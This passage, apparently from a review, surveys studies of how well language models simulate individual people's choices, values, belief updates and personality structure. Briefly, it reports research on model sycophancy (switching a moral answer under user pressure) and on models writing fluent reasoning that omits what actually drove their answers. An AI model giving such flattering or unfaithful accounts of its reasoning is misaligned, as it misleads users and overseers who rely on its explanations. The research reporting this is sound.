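| Public goods game: share contributed | 74% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
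| Prisoner's dilemma: share who cooperated | 64% | 100% | 98% | 70% |

Most of the score comes from the public goods game. The simulated players contributed 18 percentage points less than people did, which adds 0.036 to the total of 0.043 when averaged over the five games. They still contributed more than half, while a player who only wanted to earn more would have contributed nothing. In the trust game they sent less than people did, which loses money, but the score excludes that error because it is in the opposite direction.

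A simpler description is that the model tends to split the money evenly, and a profile hardly changes this. With no information about the person, it sent half and contributed half. The study's supplement explains these averages the same way. The results for the fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B also show that the score reveals little about motive. This model sent 90% in the trust game, 22 percentage points more than people did, and that difference alone accounts for its score of 0.044. It also contributed 90% to the common pot. Its score is nearly the same as that of Opus 5.5, although it gave too much money and Opus 5.5 was too cautious.

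A bias in the averages also can't explain why the model fails to tell people apart, since a constant error doesn't affect the correlation across people. In the prisoner's dilemma, interviews brought the average closer to reality, with simulated players cooperating 75% of the time instead of 98%. But 40% of the predictions were wrong with the interview, compared with 37% with demographics. The published figures imply that nearly six in ten of the players the model predicted would defect had actually cooperated.

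### Whether the profile lacks the right information

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. They cite earlier research in which the prospect of a good reputation made self-interested people more generous but had less effect on people who were already generous. Two people who describe themselves similarly could therefore act differently when nobody is watching.

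This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because the researchers did not vary the stakes or the audience, or ask people how they would play for imaginary money. A more ordinary explanation is that an interview about someone's childhood, work and politics may contain little about how they divide $5 with a stranger. Profiles also predict survey answers poorly when they don't cover the subject. If missing information is the whole problem, the model should do just as badly on an unpaid version of the games, but if incentives are the problem, it should predict the unpaid choices better than the paid ones.

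To fill gaps in the interviews, Park and colleagues propose adding other data, including a short test in which people divide hypothetical sums between themselves and others, and a record of actual behaviour, such as a log of someone's computer use.

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* tests profiles built from behaviour. It maps the preferences of about 268,000 people who reviewed products on Amazon, then places simulated shoppers on the same map, each based on a real user's history. These shoppers were far closer to the real distribution than invented ones, and scored 0.72 to 0.85 for ranking products correctly. But they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real users' range of preferences. On a scale where 1 means identical, shoppers in the same group had a similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real users. Even good predictions vary less than real behaviour, but simulated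 shoppers this similar can preserve little of what distinguishes one customer from another. Reviews also mix conduct with opinion, since they record what people say about products they usually paid for.

### Personas that change answers but not behaviour

A model may also describe itself one way and behave another. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires on personality and self-control to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several from the Llama and Qwen families. They then gave the models tasks adapted from psychology. In a test of risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides.

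In people, such traits are related to behaviour. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction human studies suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models came somewhat closer to the human pattern, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly better than chance.

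The result on personas matters more for simulation. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95) but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy (0.03). Researchers who checked only the questionnaire would have concluded that the persona worked.

Han and colleagues studied the models' own traits and general instructions such as "be agreeable". They did not build copies of real people, so they could not compare the models' card-turning or conformity with any particular person's. An agreeable person also doesn't necessarily give way on a moral dilemma. The study is a reason to test a simulated Denise's conduct separately from her answers, but it can't show that the simulation would fail.

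Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found a similar gap with demographic personas and offered a partial explanation. They gave eight open models questionnaires on values and personality. They also took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five prewritten replies, and calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. Earlier research had linked the replies to values and traits by asking 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking.

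Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between a questionnaire and the replies the model was likely to write was only about 0.3. Demographic personas shifted the questionnaire answers as one would expect from real people, but produced no such shift in the replies. Song and colleagues suggest that it is easy to tell what a questionnaire item measures. A statement about the importance of being rich is obviously about wealth, so a model can work out which answer fits the character. When they reworded items to make the subject less obvious, models answered less consistently.

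Human participants did give higher similarity ratings to replies that matched their own scores on the value and personality questionnaires. The comparison with models isn't quite even, because people judged replies they read, while models were measured on what they would write. The personas also described groups rather than individuals, and a detailed interview might affect a model's replies more than a demographic label does.

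### Working out a value from someone's choices

If a model can't rely on what people say about themselves, it might infer their values from their choices. To test whether models do this, Ashkinaze and colleagues first tied a value to a surface feature and then separated the two.

1. The researchers pick two values and two surface features. In one case, the values are avoiding harm and correcting past errors, and the features are frequent and infrequent updates.
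2. They construct a user who chooses between AI assistants for legal work. The user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and sends frequent updates to one that corrects past errors and sends few.
3. The model reads a handful of these choices, or as many as 40. Harm avoidance and frequent updates explain all of them equally well.
4. The researchers swap the features. Now one assistant avoids harm but rarely sends updates, and the other corrects past errors and sends updates often.
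5. The model predicts which assistant the user would choose. Picking the one that avoids harm counts as following the value, and picking the one with frequent updates counts as following the surface feature.

The benchmark uses 11 values. Six are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and repairing past wrongs. The other five, such as tradition and security, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Crowdworkers helped select 20 pairs of surface features that seemed shallow and about equally desirable, such as formal and informal address. Another group correctly matched the written options to their intended values and features 98% of the time.

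A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the feature would score 0, and a coin toss would score 0.5. The nine models averaged 0.30 over 104,725 predictions, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family in three of five comparisons. In a follow-up test, asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because the explanations often focused on surface features. Telling the models to follow the user's underlying values raised the average only to 0.33.

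#### What a score of 0.30 means

These figures don't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. The constructed user's choices contain no evidence about whether the value or the feature matters, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this clear:

$$\frac{P(\text{value}\mid\text{choices})}{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{choices})}=\frac{P(\text{value})}{P(\text{feature})}\times\frac{P(\text{choices}\mid\text{value})}{P(\text{choices}\mid\text{feature})}$$

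Both explanations predict every choice, so the last fraction equals 1, and the odds after reading the choices are the same as before. This fits the finding that 40 examples gave the same score as 20 and almost the same as a few. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation a model defaults to when the evidence supports both equally, and these models favoured the surface feature by about seven to three.

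The researchers tested people only on checks of the materials, not on the main task, so it is unknown whether people would assume something different. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that values don't always guide choices, so it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. For example, a user's preference for frequent updates from a legal assistant may not reflect a broader value.

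The models did much better when the researchers named the value. When told that a user valued avoiding harm over correcting errors, they picked the matching option 95.3% of the time, compared with 91% for people. Ashkinaze and colleagues reasonably conclude that models have trouble inferring which value lies behind a pattern of choices, but naming the value was not the only change. The models were also shown no earlier choices, and the options kept their original pairing, so no familiar surface feature favoured the other answer. The result shows that models can recognise a value in a description. Naming the value while keeping the misleading examples would test whether they can still apply it.

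The users were invented, and their choices concerned descriptions of AI assistants written by a language model. In real life, a value and a surface feature seldom go together perfectly. Even one appointment with a talkative dermatologist would be evidence that Denise cares more about explanation than about family medicine. The models also learned only from examples in the prompt, so the results don't show what fine-tuning on someone's choices would do. All nine models are now old, and a newer one might make different assumptions. When building a profile, it helps to include choices that separate the likely explanations, or to ask the person why they made their choices.

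### Giving the model a person's values directly

Since models recognise a value when someone names it, researchers could measure a person's values with a questionnaire and put them in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried this with a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, which has 19 values in its refined form. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate how much they resemble that person. The researchers average the ratings for each value and subtract the respondent's overall average, so a negative score means that the value matters less to the respondent than their values do on average.

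Not all 19 values bear on every question. For each request, a language model rates the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies that by the person's score:

$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

Here $u_v$ is how much the person prioritises value $v$, and $r_v$ is its relevance. Suppose Denise asks whether to raise her upstairs tenant's rent, and her scores are 0.9 for caring about people close to her, 0.6 for personal security and −0.8 for wealth. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 0.9, 0.3 and −0.8. The system then prompts the model to base its advice on caring and security, and to give wealth less weight.

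The researchers tested 152 real profiles, chosen for variety from a survey of 959 Americans, on invented dilemmas in which values conflict. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each relevant value, and the researchers correlated those ratings with the person's profile.

| What the model received | Correlation between profile and reply |
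|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 |
| Demographics | 0.133 |
| All 19 values | 0.292 |
| The two selected values | 0.372 |
| The two selected values, plus fine-tuning on them | 0.522 |

Demographics were almost useless here, and two well-chosen values worked better than the full list. Deng and colleagues similarly found that a model predicted purchases better from seven relevant survey answers, with a rule for using them, than from a whole survey history. The fine-tuning used one adapter per value rather than per person, so the same adapters can be used for anyone with a profile.

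Human readers noticed much less of a difference. In a separate study, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Prompting with the two selected values raised the ratings for those values from 4.44 to 4.62. Ordinary replies already expressed the values fairly strongly, which left limited room for improvement, and the study didn't include the fine-tuned version that had the highest correlation. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.48, so they reflected something that people also see. But it may give higher ratings than people do to replies that merely mention security or caring.

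The replies also matched people's profiles less closely when those people prioritised power, status or achievement than when they prioritised concern for others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' cautious, helpful defaults make the first group harder to imitate. The economic games provide mixed evidence for this, since Opus 5.5 with an empty profile always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but contributed less than real people in the public goods game.

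Poole and Jahanbakhsh write that their goal is "not to predict user choices". Their measure compares the values in a piece of advice with a person's questionnaire answers, not with anything the person did. Given Denise's profile, the model might advise her to go easy on her tenant, and she might agree but still raise the rent by 12%. Advice that reflects the values she professes could be what she wants from an assistant, but a simulation of her conduct would have to predict the increase. Researchers could test whether a value profile helps predict conduct by giving the questionnaire to people who also play economic games for money, then checking whether the profile improves predictions of who gives more.

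## Whether a simulated person reasons and changes their mind like the real one

A model that relies on Denise's party may correctly predict that she supports the rent cap, even though her real reason is the eviction. Her reaction to news can expose the mistake, because someone who supported the cap because of their party would react differently.

| News | Denise, who is thinking of the eviction | The model, which relies on her party |
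|---|---|---|
| Her party's leaders turn against the cap | Her support stays the same | Predicts less support |
| A new law stops landlords evicting tenants without good cause | Her support falls, because the cap now matters less to her | Predicts no change |

The model gets Denise's opinion right but both of her reactions wrong. Predicting change is therefore a stronger test than predicting an opinion, as long as the score measures change. If Denise moves from 8 to 7 on a ten-point scale, a model that repeats her old answer is only one point off, but it has missed the change. People often keep their opinions, so a model that never predicts a change can look accurate.

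### Beliefs and updates in HugAgent

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of prediction on the same people. They recruited more than 120 participants online and kept 54 after quality checks. The topics were universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning changes that would allow taller apartment buildings.

Participants first filled in a questionnaire, rating their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance to them of each listed reason from 1 to 5. They then read about possible developments, such as rents falling after a zoning change, and gave new ratings.

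In a separate interview, a chatbot had participants think aloud about the topic, by voice or in writing. The chatbot turned their answers into a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows such as one from privacy to support for cameras. It based its next questions on gaps in the diagram. The researchers dropped anyone whose diagram had fewer than five concepts, so the sample probably over-represents people who explain themselves readily.

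The benchmark represents a belief as a stance plus a set of weights on reasons:

$$b_t = (s_t, \mathbf{w}_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = U(b_t, e)$$

Here $s_t$ is the person's stance at time $t$, $\mathbf{w}_t$ holds the weights, $e$ is the new evidence, and $U$ stands for whatever process turns the old belief into the new one. In 356 test items, a model reads part of the interview and infers whether the person thinks one thing helps or harms another. In the other 1,386, it predicts the person's stance or weights after the new evidence. One example concerns cameras:

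| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Interview answer about reliable technology | People will oppose a system they can't trust |
| Interview answer about the main cause of support | Safety comes first, because people want to feel secure |
| Interview answer about community trust | It depends on past experience and takes time to build |
| Interview answer about fairness | The system should treat all groups the same |
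| Belief to infer | Does the person think more accurate and reliable technology raises or lowers support for cameras? |
| Correct answer | Raises it |
| Update to predict | What if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem? |
| Correct answer | Stance 8 out of 10; privacy matters 4 out of 5, freedom 1, persistence of the policy 1 |

The first interview answer nearly reveals the belief. The update is harder to predict because none of the four answers mentions privacy, the reason that mattered most. The scoring is lenient, however. A predicted stance counts as correct if it is within two points, so anything from 6 to 10 counts here, and a predicted weight may be off by one.

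| Source of the prediction | Beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| The participants, two weeks later | 84.84% | 85.66% |
| Best model on each task | 77.57% (Qwen-plus) | 68.61% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on the same topic | 74.66% | 63.11% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview on another topic | 58.56% | 44.64% |
| GPT-4o with another person's interview on the same topic | 54.45% | 39.30% |
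| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.49% | 39.83% |
| Most common answer | 65.77% | 58.18% |
| Random guess | 51.89% | 43.12% |

The best models scored below the participants' own retest consistency, by about 7 points on beliefs and 17 on updates. The retest figures come from only 13 people, so the gap on beliefs might be due to who happened to take part, but the gap on updates is too large for that.

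The most common answer is a demanding baseline for updates. GPT-4o beat it by only five points, and Qwen-max by less than one. (The baseline itself needs checking, because its reported average error is too large to be consistent with its accuracy.)

Li, Mo and colleagues also scored the direction of change, on which the models seem to do much better. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 83.3%, close to the participants' 88.9%. But only 30% of this score depends on whether the model recognised if an opinion had changed. The other 70% depends on getting the direction right, and counts only cases in which both the person and the model changed. On healthcare, Gemini correctly judged whether an opinion had changed 38% of the time, but still scored 81% because it got the direction right in every case that counted. The usual error across models was to predict no change when the person had changed.

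### Swapping the interviews

To find out what the models were using from the interviews, the researchers ran an identity shuffle, in which GPT-4o predicted one person's answers from another person's interview on the same topic. These predictions were no better than those based on demographics alone, so reading about the topic was not enough to help.

In the other swap, GPT-4o had the right person's interview but on a different topic. It inferred beliefs about as well as it did from demographics, and predicted belief updates only slightly better than random guessing. If the model had inferred something general about the person, such as a fear of crime that shapes their views on both cameras and housing, some of that should have carried over to the other topic.

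Li, Mo and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic. In the camera example, a model can answer correctly by connecting an untrustworthy system with unreliable technology, without modeling how the person thinks more broadly.

The results fit that reading, but another possible explanation is that someone's views on healthcare reveal little about their views on zoning, in which case no predictor could do well. The researchers argue against this, citing a participant who feared crime and disliked redistribution on every topic. Results varied widely among the four people they examined closely. For one, GPT-4o predicted 84% of updates correctly from an interview on another topic, compared with 92% from one on the same topic and 39% with no interview. For another, an interview on a different topic was no better than no interview. Testing human readers on the same interviews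 could show how much transfer is possible, but the study did not do this.

Longer interviews didn't help with predicting updates either. Using the full transcript instead of five answers raised accuracy on beliefs by about five points, though with wide uncertainty, and changed accuracy on updates by less than one point. In a smaller test on cameras, removing the first seven answers made predictions much worse, while replacing everything after them with questions about the weather did no harm, which suggests that people tend to give their decisive reasons early.

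A single reason can affect which news would change a person's mind. In one published transcript, a 30-year-old homeowner opposes taller buildings, expecting poorer neighbours to bring crime. The homeowner already accepts that rents might fall, but says safety matters more. News that rents had dropped by 10–15%, one of the questionnaire's scenarios, should therefore do little to change their mind, whereas news about crime might.

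### Changing views after reading comments

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, July 2026) recorded real changes of mind, whereas participants in *HugAgent* only imagined how they would react to events. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic, rated their agreement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

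Six models then simulated each participant. Each model received the same comments and the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic, and real starting stance. Stances run from −2 to 2. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which averages 0 for unrelated rankings.

| Model | Human minus simulated stance, on average | Average error | Agreement on ranking the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
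| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

Given the true starting stance, every model except Llama 3.3 70B had no detectable lean towards agreement or disagreement. This is a modest success, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 mini had the smallest lean but the second-largest error. The main results also don't show how well a model would do by repeating each person's starting stance, so it is hard to say how good an average error of 0.64 is.

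The models needed to be given each participant's starting stance. When they had to guess it from the rest of the profile, all six got the distribution of starting stances wrong, and their final stances then differed systematically from people's. Leaving out demographics and personality made no consistent difference in the three models that the researchers tested this way. Those traits barely predicted how the real participants changed their minds, so they gave the models little useful information.

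Pohl and colleagues found three biases across the models:

- They predicted too many neutral stances and too few strong ones, although Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini partly departed from this pattern.
- They changed their stance more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.
- Their rankings of the comments were unrelated to the participants' rankings.

Caution may explain some of the small, frequent changes. A forecaster who can't tell whether someone will move two points or stay put might predict a move of one point. That limits the possible error, but it describes a change of mind that the person wouldn't make in either case.

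The rankings are more direct evidence about reasons. People disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, whereas each model tended to rank the same comments highly whoever it was simulating. Participants ranked the comments only once, so some of their disagreement may be noise. Still, the models could barely predict which argument would appeal to which person.

The wording of the question also affected some models differently from people. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of basic income and half saw one against it. Average support fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. In Gemini 3 Flash's answers, support fell by 0.54 points with the favourable statement and by only 0.05 with the opposing one.

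These errors could accumulate in simulations of online debates, where each round starts from the stances the previous round produced. Even if the first round uses real people's stances, later rounds may start from stances that real people wouldn't hold. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift", though they tested only a single round.

### Too stubborn or too easily persuaded

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, also found that models revised their ratings more than the people they were simulating. They used 12 open models to simulate 341 participants from their demographics and personality scores. The participants had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings, and been allowed to revise their own. The models' revisions correlated only weakly with those of the person they were simulating.

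Most of the models also conformed more than people did. The correlation between distance from the group's average and how far the rating moved was about 0.32 for people, and averaged 0.47 for the six models that don't reason before answering. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the starting rating. Random variation in that rating therefore raises the correlation, and the researchers ran the models at a setting that makes answers more random. The models also had to guess each person's starting belief, and they did so poorly, with a correlation of 0.31 at best between guessed and real beliefs.

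A study of real online arguments found that models had no common tendency either to accept or to resist persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges, and publicly mark the replies that change their view. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models played the person who had written the post and judged whether each reply changed their mind.

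The models' predictions agreed only slightly with the real outcomes, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by accepting replies that hadn't.

The models and the posters also responded to different features of the replies. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade the posters, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. When Chen and colleagues told the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade. Whether a model predicts that someone will change their mind therefore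 depends partly on how the request is framed.

This is a difficult test of individual fidelity, because a single post gives little information about its writer. The outcomes are also imperfect, since the poster may never have read some of the replies that count as failures. Without human judges doing the same task, it is unclear how much better anyone could do.

The studies don't show that models are generally too stubborn or generally too easily persuaded. How often a model changes its answer may depend less on the situation than it does for people. The *HugAgent* participants imagined a policy turning out well or badly, which is a good reason to reconsider, while Pohl and colleagues' participants read three comments by strangers, which is a weaker one. A model that changes its answer moderately often in both situations would look stubborn in the first study and easily persuaded in the second.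 None of the studies tested this directly.

### Predicting a purchase from someone's reasons

Another way to test simulated reasons is to check whether they help predict what people decide. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026), 94 women in India read about a cheap Ayurvedic sunscreen, a dermatologist's formula and an expensive Korean brand. They rated how likely they were to buy each one, from 1 to 5, and explained why.

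Language models that didn't see the ratings sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price or trust in the evidence, and marked each as a reason for or against buying. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings. Its average error was 0.86 points when it used the women's backgrounds, their sunscreen habits and the products' features, and 0.63 when it also used the women's own reasons.

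For 30 difficult cases, a language model from the GPT-5 family instead predicted the woman's reasons from the same background information, without access to her explanation or rating. The researchers fed the predicted reasons into the same statistical model.

| Reasons used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Real reasons, shuffled between cases | 1.85 |
| Simulated | 2.28 |

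The simulated reasons were worse than no reasons. Pandey and Jajoo attribute this mainly to "concept echoing", in which the model repeats a product's selling points as if they had persuaded the customer. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulation might give those ingredients as her reason to buy. The model found 62.5% of the reasons the women gave, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were correct, which implies that it listed about three times as many reasons as the women did.

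The comparison favours the women's own reasons because they wrote them after giving the rating, so someone who had just rated a sunscreen 2 out of 5 would explain why she gave it a 2. That advantage doesn't explain why using simulated reasons did worse than using no reasons. The long lists of selling points may be the cause, since the statistical model had learned from much shorter lists that included objections.

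### The argument for simulating reasons

Kim and Boggust (2026), in *What People Almost Did*, argue that matching behaviour isn't enough for many of the purposes that simulations serve. Their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers use simulations to explain behaviour and choose interventions, as well as to forecast what people will do.
2. The best intervention depends on why people act as they do. If a pregnant woman misses automated health calls because she shares a phone, officials need another way to reach her. If she distrusts the caller, they need to win her trust.
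3. Behaviour doesn't reveal the reason. Both women miss the call. A single reason can also lead to opposite behaviour, as when worries about privacy make some teenagers withdraw from social media and others overshare.
4. A simulation can therefore match the behaviour on record and still point to the wrong intervention.

They conclude that researchers should record the situation, the simulated reasoning and the action together, and check whether the reasoning matches what the people concerned would say. They call this match "representational adequacy". Adequacy depends on the purpose, so a simulation could be good enough for studying fear of judgement among teenagers but useless for studying addiction. They accept that matching behaviour is enough if the only aim is to forecast it.

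The argument is convincing when the record covers only one situation. Kim and Boggust also claim that no test of behaviour can solve the problem, which seems too strong. Behaviour can distinguish between reasons when researchers change the situation in the right way and observe what people do. For example, if officials give both women their own phones, the one who was sharing a phone will probably start answering, and the one who distrusts the caller probably won't.

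Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, make a more ambitious case. Several of them also worked on *HugAgent*. Drawing on cognitive science, they start from the premise that people reason about causes and effects, reuse pieces of reasoning across topics, and revise their beliefs when circumstances change. Their next premise is that a language model can produce plausible opinions without doing any of this. They infer that a faithful simulation needs an explicit structure of beliefs, and propose three properties to test:

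- Traceability: researchers can follow the steps that led to an opinion.
- Counterfactual adaptability: the opinion changes in a predictable way when an assumption changes.
- Compositionality: the same piece of reasoning appears in different topics where it applies.

One proposal is to build a diagram of causes and effects from each person's interview. In an illustrative example, a participant thinks people worry less about privacy when they know how camera footage is used. Setting transparency to "high" in the participant's diagram lowers the probability of privacy concerns from 0.7 to 0.3, and of opposition to cameras from 0.7 to 0.2.

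The premises support testing a simulation on changed circumstances and new topics. They don't show that the model needs an explicit diagram, since an ordinary language model might pass those tests without one. *HugAgent* doesn't settle this, because it didn't test any models that reasoned with such a diagram. It tested ordinary models and a few with added retrieval or memory, which didn't clearly help.

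Li, Wu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that real people are often inconsistent. They don't expect a simulation to be perfectly logical, but they say it should reproduce how a person arrives at contradictory views and when those contradictions persist.

### Explanations made up after the fact

People's accounts of their own reasons may be wrong. Denise could have picked up her opinion from friends and thought of the eviction only when an interviewer asked her to explain it. A model that gave the same explanation would match how she talks about her opinion, which may be useful, but it wouldn't match how she formed it.

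Kim and Boggust concede that people have only partial access to their own reasoning and may adjust their accounts to look better. They recommend comparing several sources, including what members of the group recognise as realistic and what earlier research has found. This can correct a simulation of a group, such as teenagers, but helps little with a simulation of one particular person. Li, Wu and colleagues reply that even a flawed human explanation draws on memories, values and ideas about causes, whereas a language model's explanation may have no lasting beliefs behind it. Even if this is true of people in general, a particular person's explanation may still be inaccurate.

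The objection affects the sunscreen study and the weights on reasons in *HugAgent*, which rely on what people report about their own thinking, more than the study by Pohl and colleagues, which needed only ratings from before and after the comments. Researchers can also test an explanation by checking what it predicts. If Denise's support for the cap doesn't fall at all after a law against unfair evictions passes, the eviction was probably less important than she thought.

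The same doubt applies to the model. Kim and Boggust cite research in which language models wrote fluent reasoning that left out what had influenced their answers. A simulated Denise could write movingly about the eviction even if the party listed in her profile had determined her answer. If the real Denise were also rationalising, her explanation could match the simulation's perfectly even though both were wrong.

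Kim and Boggust suggest editing individual reasons in the model's written reasoning and checking whether its action changes as it should. For example, researchers could delete the eviction from the reasoning and have the model answer again. If it still predicts that Denise supports the cap, the eviction probably wasn't necessary to the prediction. They could also change Denise's party in the profile and leave her interview unchanged. If the model still writes about the eviction but now predicts that she opposes the cap, her party influenced the answer in a way that the written reasoning left out.

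## Whether the simulation organises traits and concepts as the person does

Denise groups rent with wages, while her brother groups it with zoning. Researchers can infer parts of how people organise ideas from which answers go together across many questions and from which things people judge to be similar, but they can't observe that organisation directly.

### How answers hang together

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, distinguish how an answer is produced from how the resulting scores relate to one another. For example, a simulation might reproduce the tendency of anxious people to be less sociable without having anything like the worry that keeps a real person at home.

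Zhang and Ma used word associations to study the process. In a large public dataset, people had read cue words and given up to three words that came to mind for each. Three models, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had done the same task without any profile. Zhang and Ma selected cues from theories of personality, stereotypes and morality, then linked each cue to its responses to form a network.

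Each model's network shared fewer than half its words with the human one. The models' word clusters still overlapped with the human clusters more than chance would predict. But the human network had a wider vocabulary and better predicted separate ratings of how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is.

Many people with different lives will produce more varied words than one model answering repeatedly, and two individuals might also share fewer than half their associations. Without a comparison between individuals, it is hard to say how unusual the models are.

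Models that play a role also produce networks unlike human ones. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), models pretended to have one of 30 common occupations, such as chef. Their networks had longer paths between words, fewer links among neighbouring words and more sharply separated clusters. The study didn't test whether a model can reproduce the associations of one particular chef.

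### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing

Zhang and Ma tested whether a personality questionnaire works the same way for real people and their simulations, a property called measurement invariance. Configural invariance requires the same items to group together in both. Metric invariance also requires each item's loading, the strength of its connection to the trait, to be the same in both.

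Suppose three items measure openness. The invented figures below show how many points each answer rises when a person's openness rises by one point.

| Item | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Visits art museums | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Enjoys arguing about ideas | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tries unfamiliar food | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.4 |

All three items belong to openness in both groups, so configural invariance holds. Metric invariance fails because the food item's loading differs between the groups. As a result, a 1.8-point gap between two total scores corresponds to a full point of openness among real people but only three-quarters of a point among simulated ones. If Denise visits every museum within driving distance but has eaten the same lunch for twenty years, a simulation with these loadings will tend to make her an adventurous eater.

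Zhang and Ma tested four newer models on two personality questionnaires, using profiles that ranged from demographics to a full set of survey answers. On the first questionnaire, Gemma-4-31B-it's answers grouped the items into the five expected traits with every kind of profile. The other three models' answers did so with some profiles and usually came close with the rest. But no simulation reached metric invariance. More than half the items had loadings that differed significantly from those in the human data, and the simulated loadings were often stronger.

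Fewer than half the loadings differed on the second questionnaire, which Zhang and Ma count as partial metric invariance. Real people's answers to that questionnaire did not sort cleanly into the five traits either.

Gemma reproduced the Big Five even when the profile contained only demographics. A model can't infer from demographics how someone's traits are related, so the grouping must come mostly from what the model has learned about personality in general. Reproducing the Big Five is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has captured anything about the person it represents.

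Richer profiles made the predicted answers more accurate, but the loadings still differed. A model can get better at predicting someone's openness score even if it combines the items differently than people do.

### Opinions that are too closely connected

Simulated answers tend to be too consistent with one another, and stronger loadings are one sign of this. Park and colleagues measured this consistency in their survey data by comparing Claude Opus 5.5's simulations with the participants' own answers.

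| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of the correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation on a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The second row comes from principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that accounts for the most variation across all the answers. A simulation built from demographics places people largely along one scale, so a simulated person's position on it predicts their views on many subjects far better than it would for a real person. The interview and survey answers removed about 60% of the excess on each of the three measures.

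Some of the remaining excess may not be an error. Random noise in people's answers weakens the correlations between them, and the simulations have little such noise. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the reliability of the two answers:

$$r_{\text{stable}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

If a typical question had a retest correlation of 0.7, the participants' 0.12 would rise to about 0.17, which is close to the 0.21 from rich profiles but still less than half the 0.36 from demographics.

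Weaker correlations between answers don't always mean a better simulation. Among the prompted simulations, those built from short self-descriptions had the weakest correlations. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, because these simulations were also the least accurate about individuals and reproduced the participants' pattern of correlations less well than the interview and survey simulations did.

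Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar flattening in a larger sample. They took 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each of them. They then calculated how many independent dimensions the answers effectively had, using a measure called the participation ratio:

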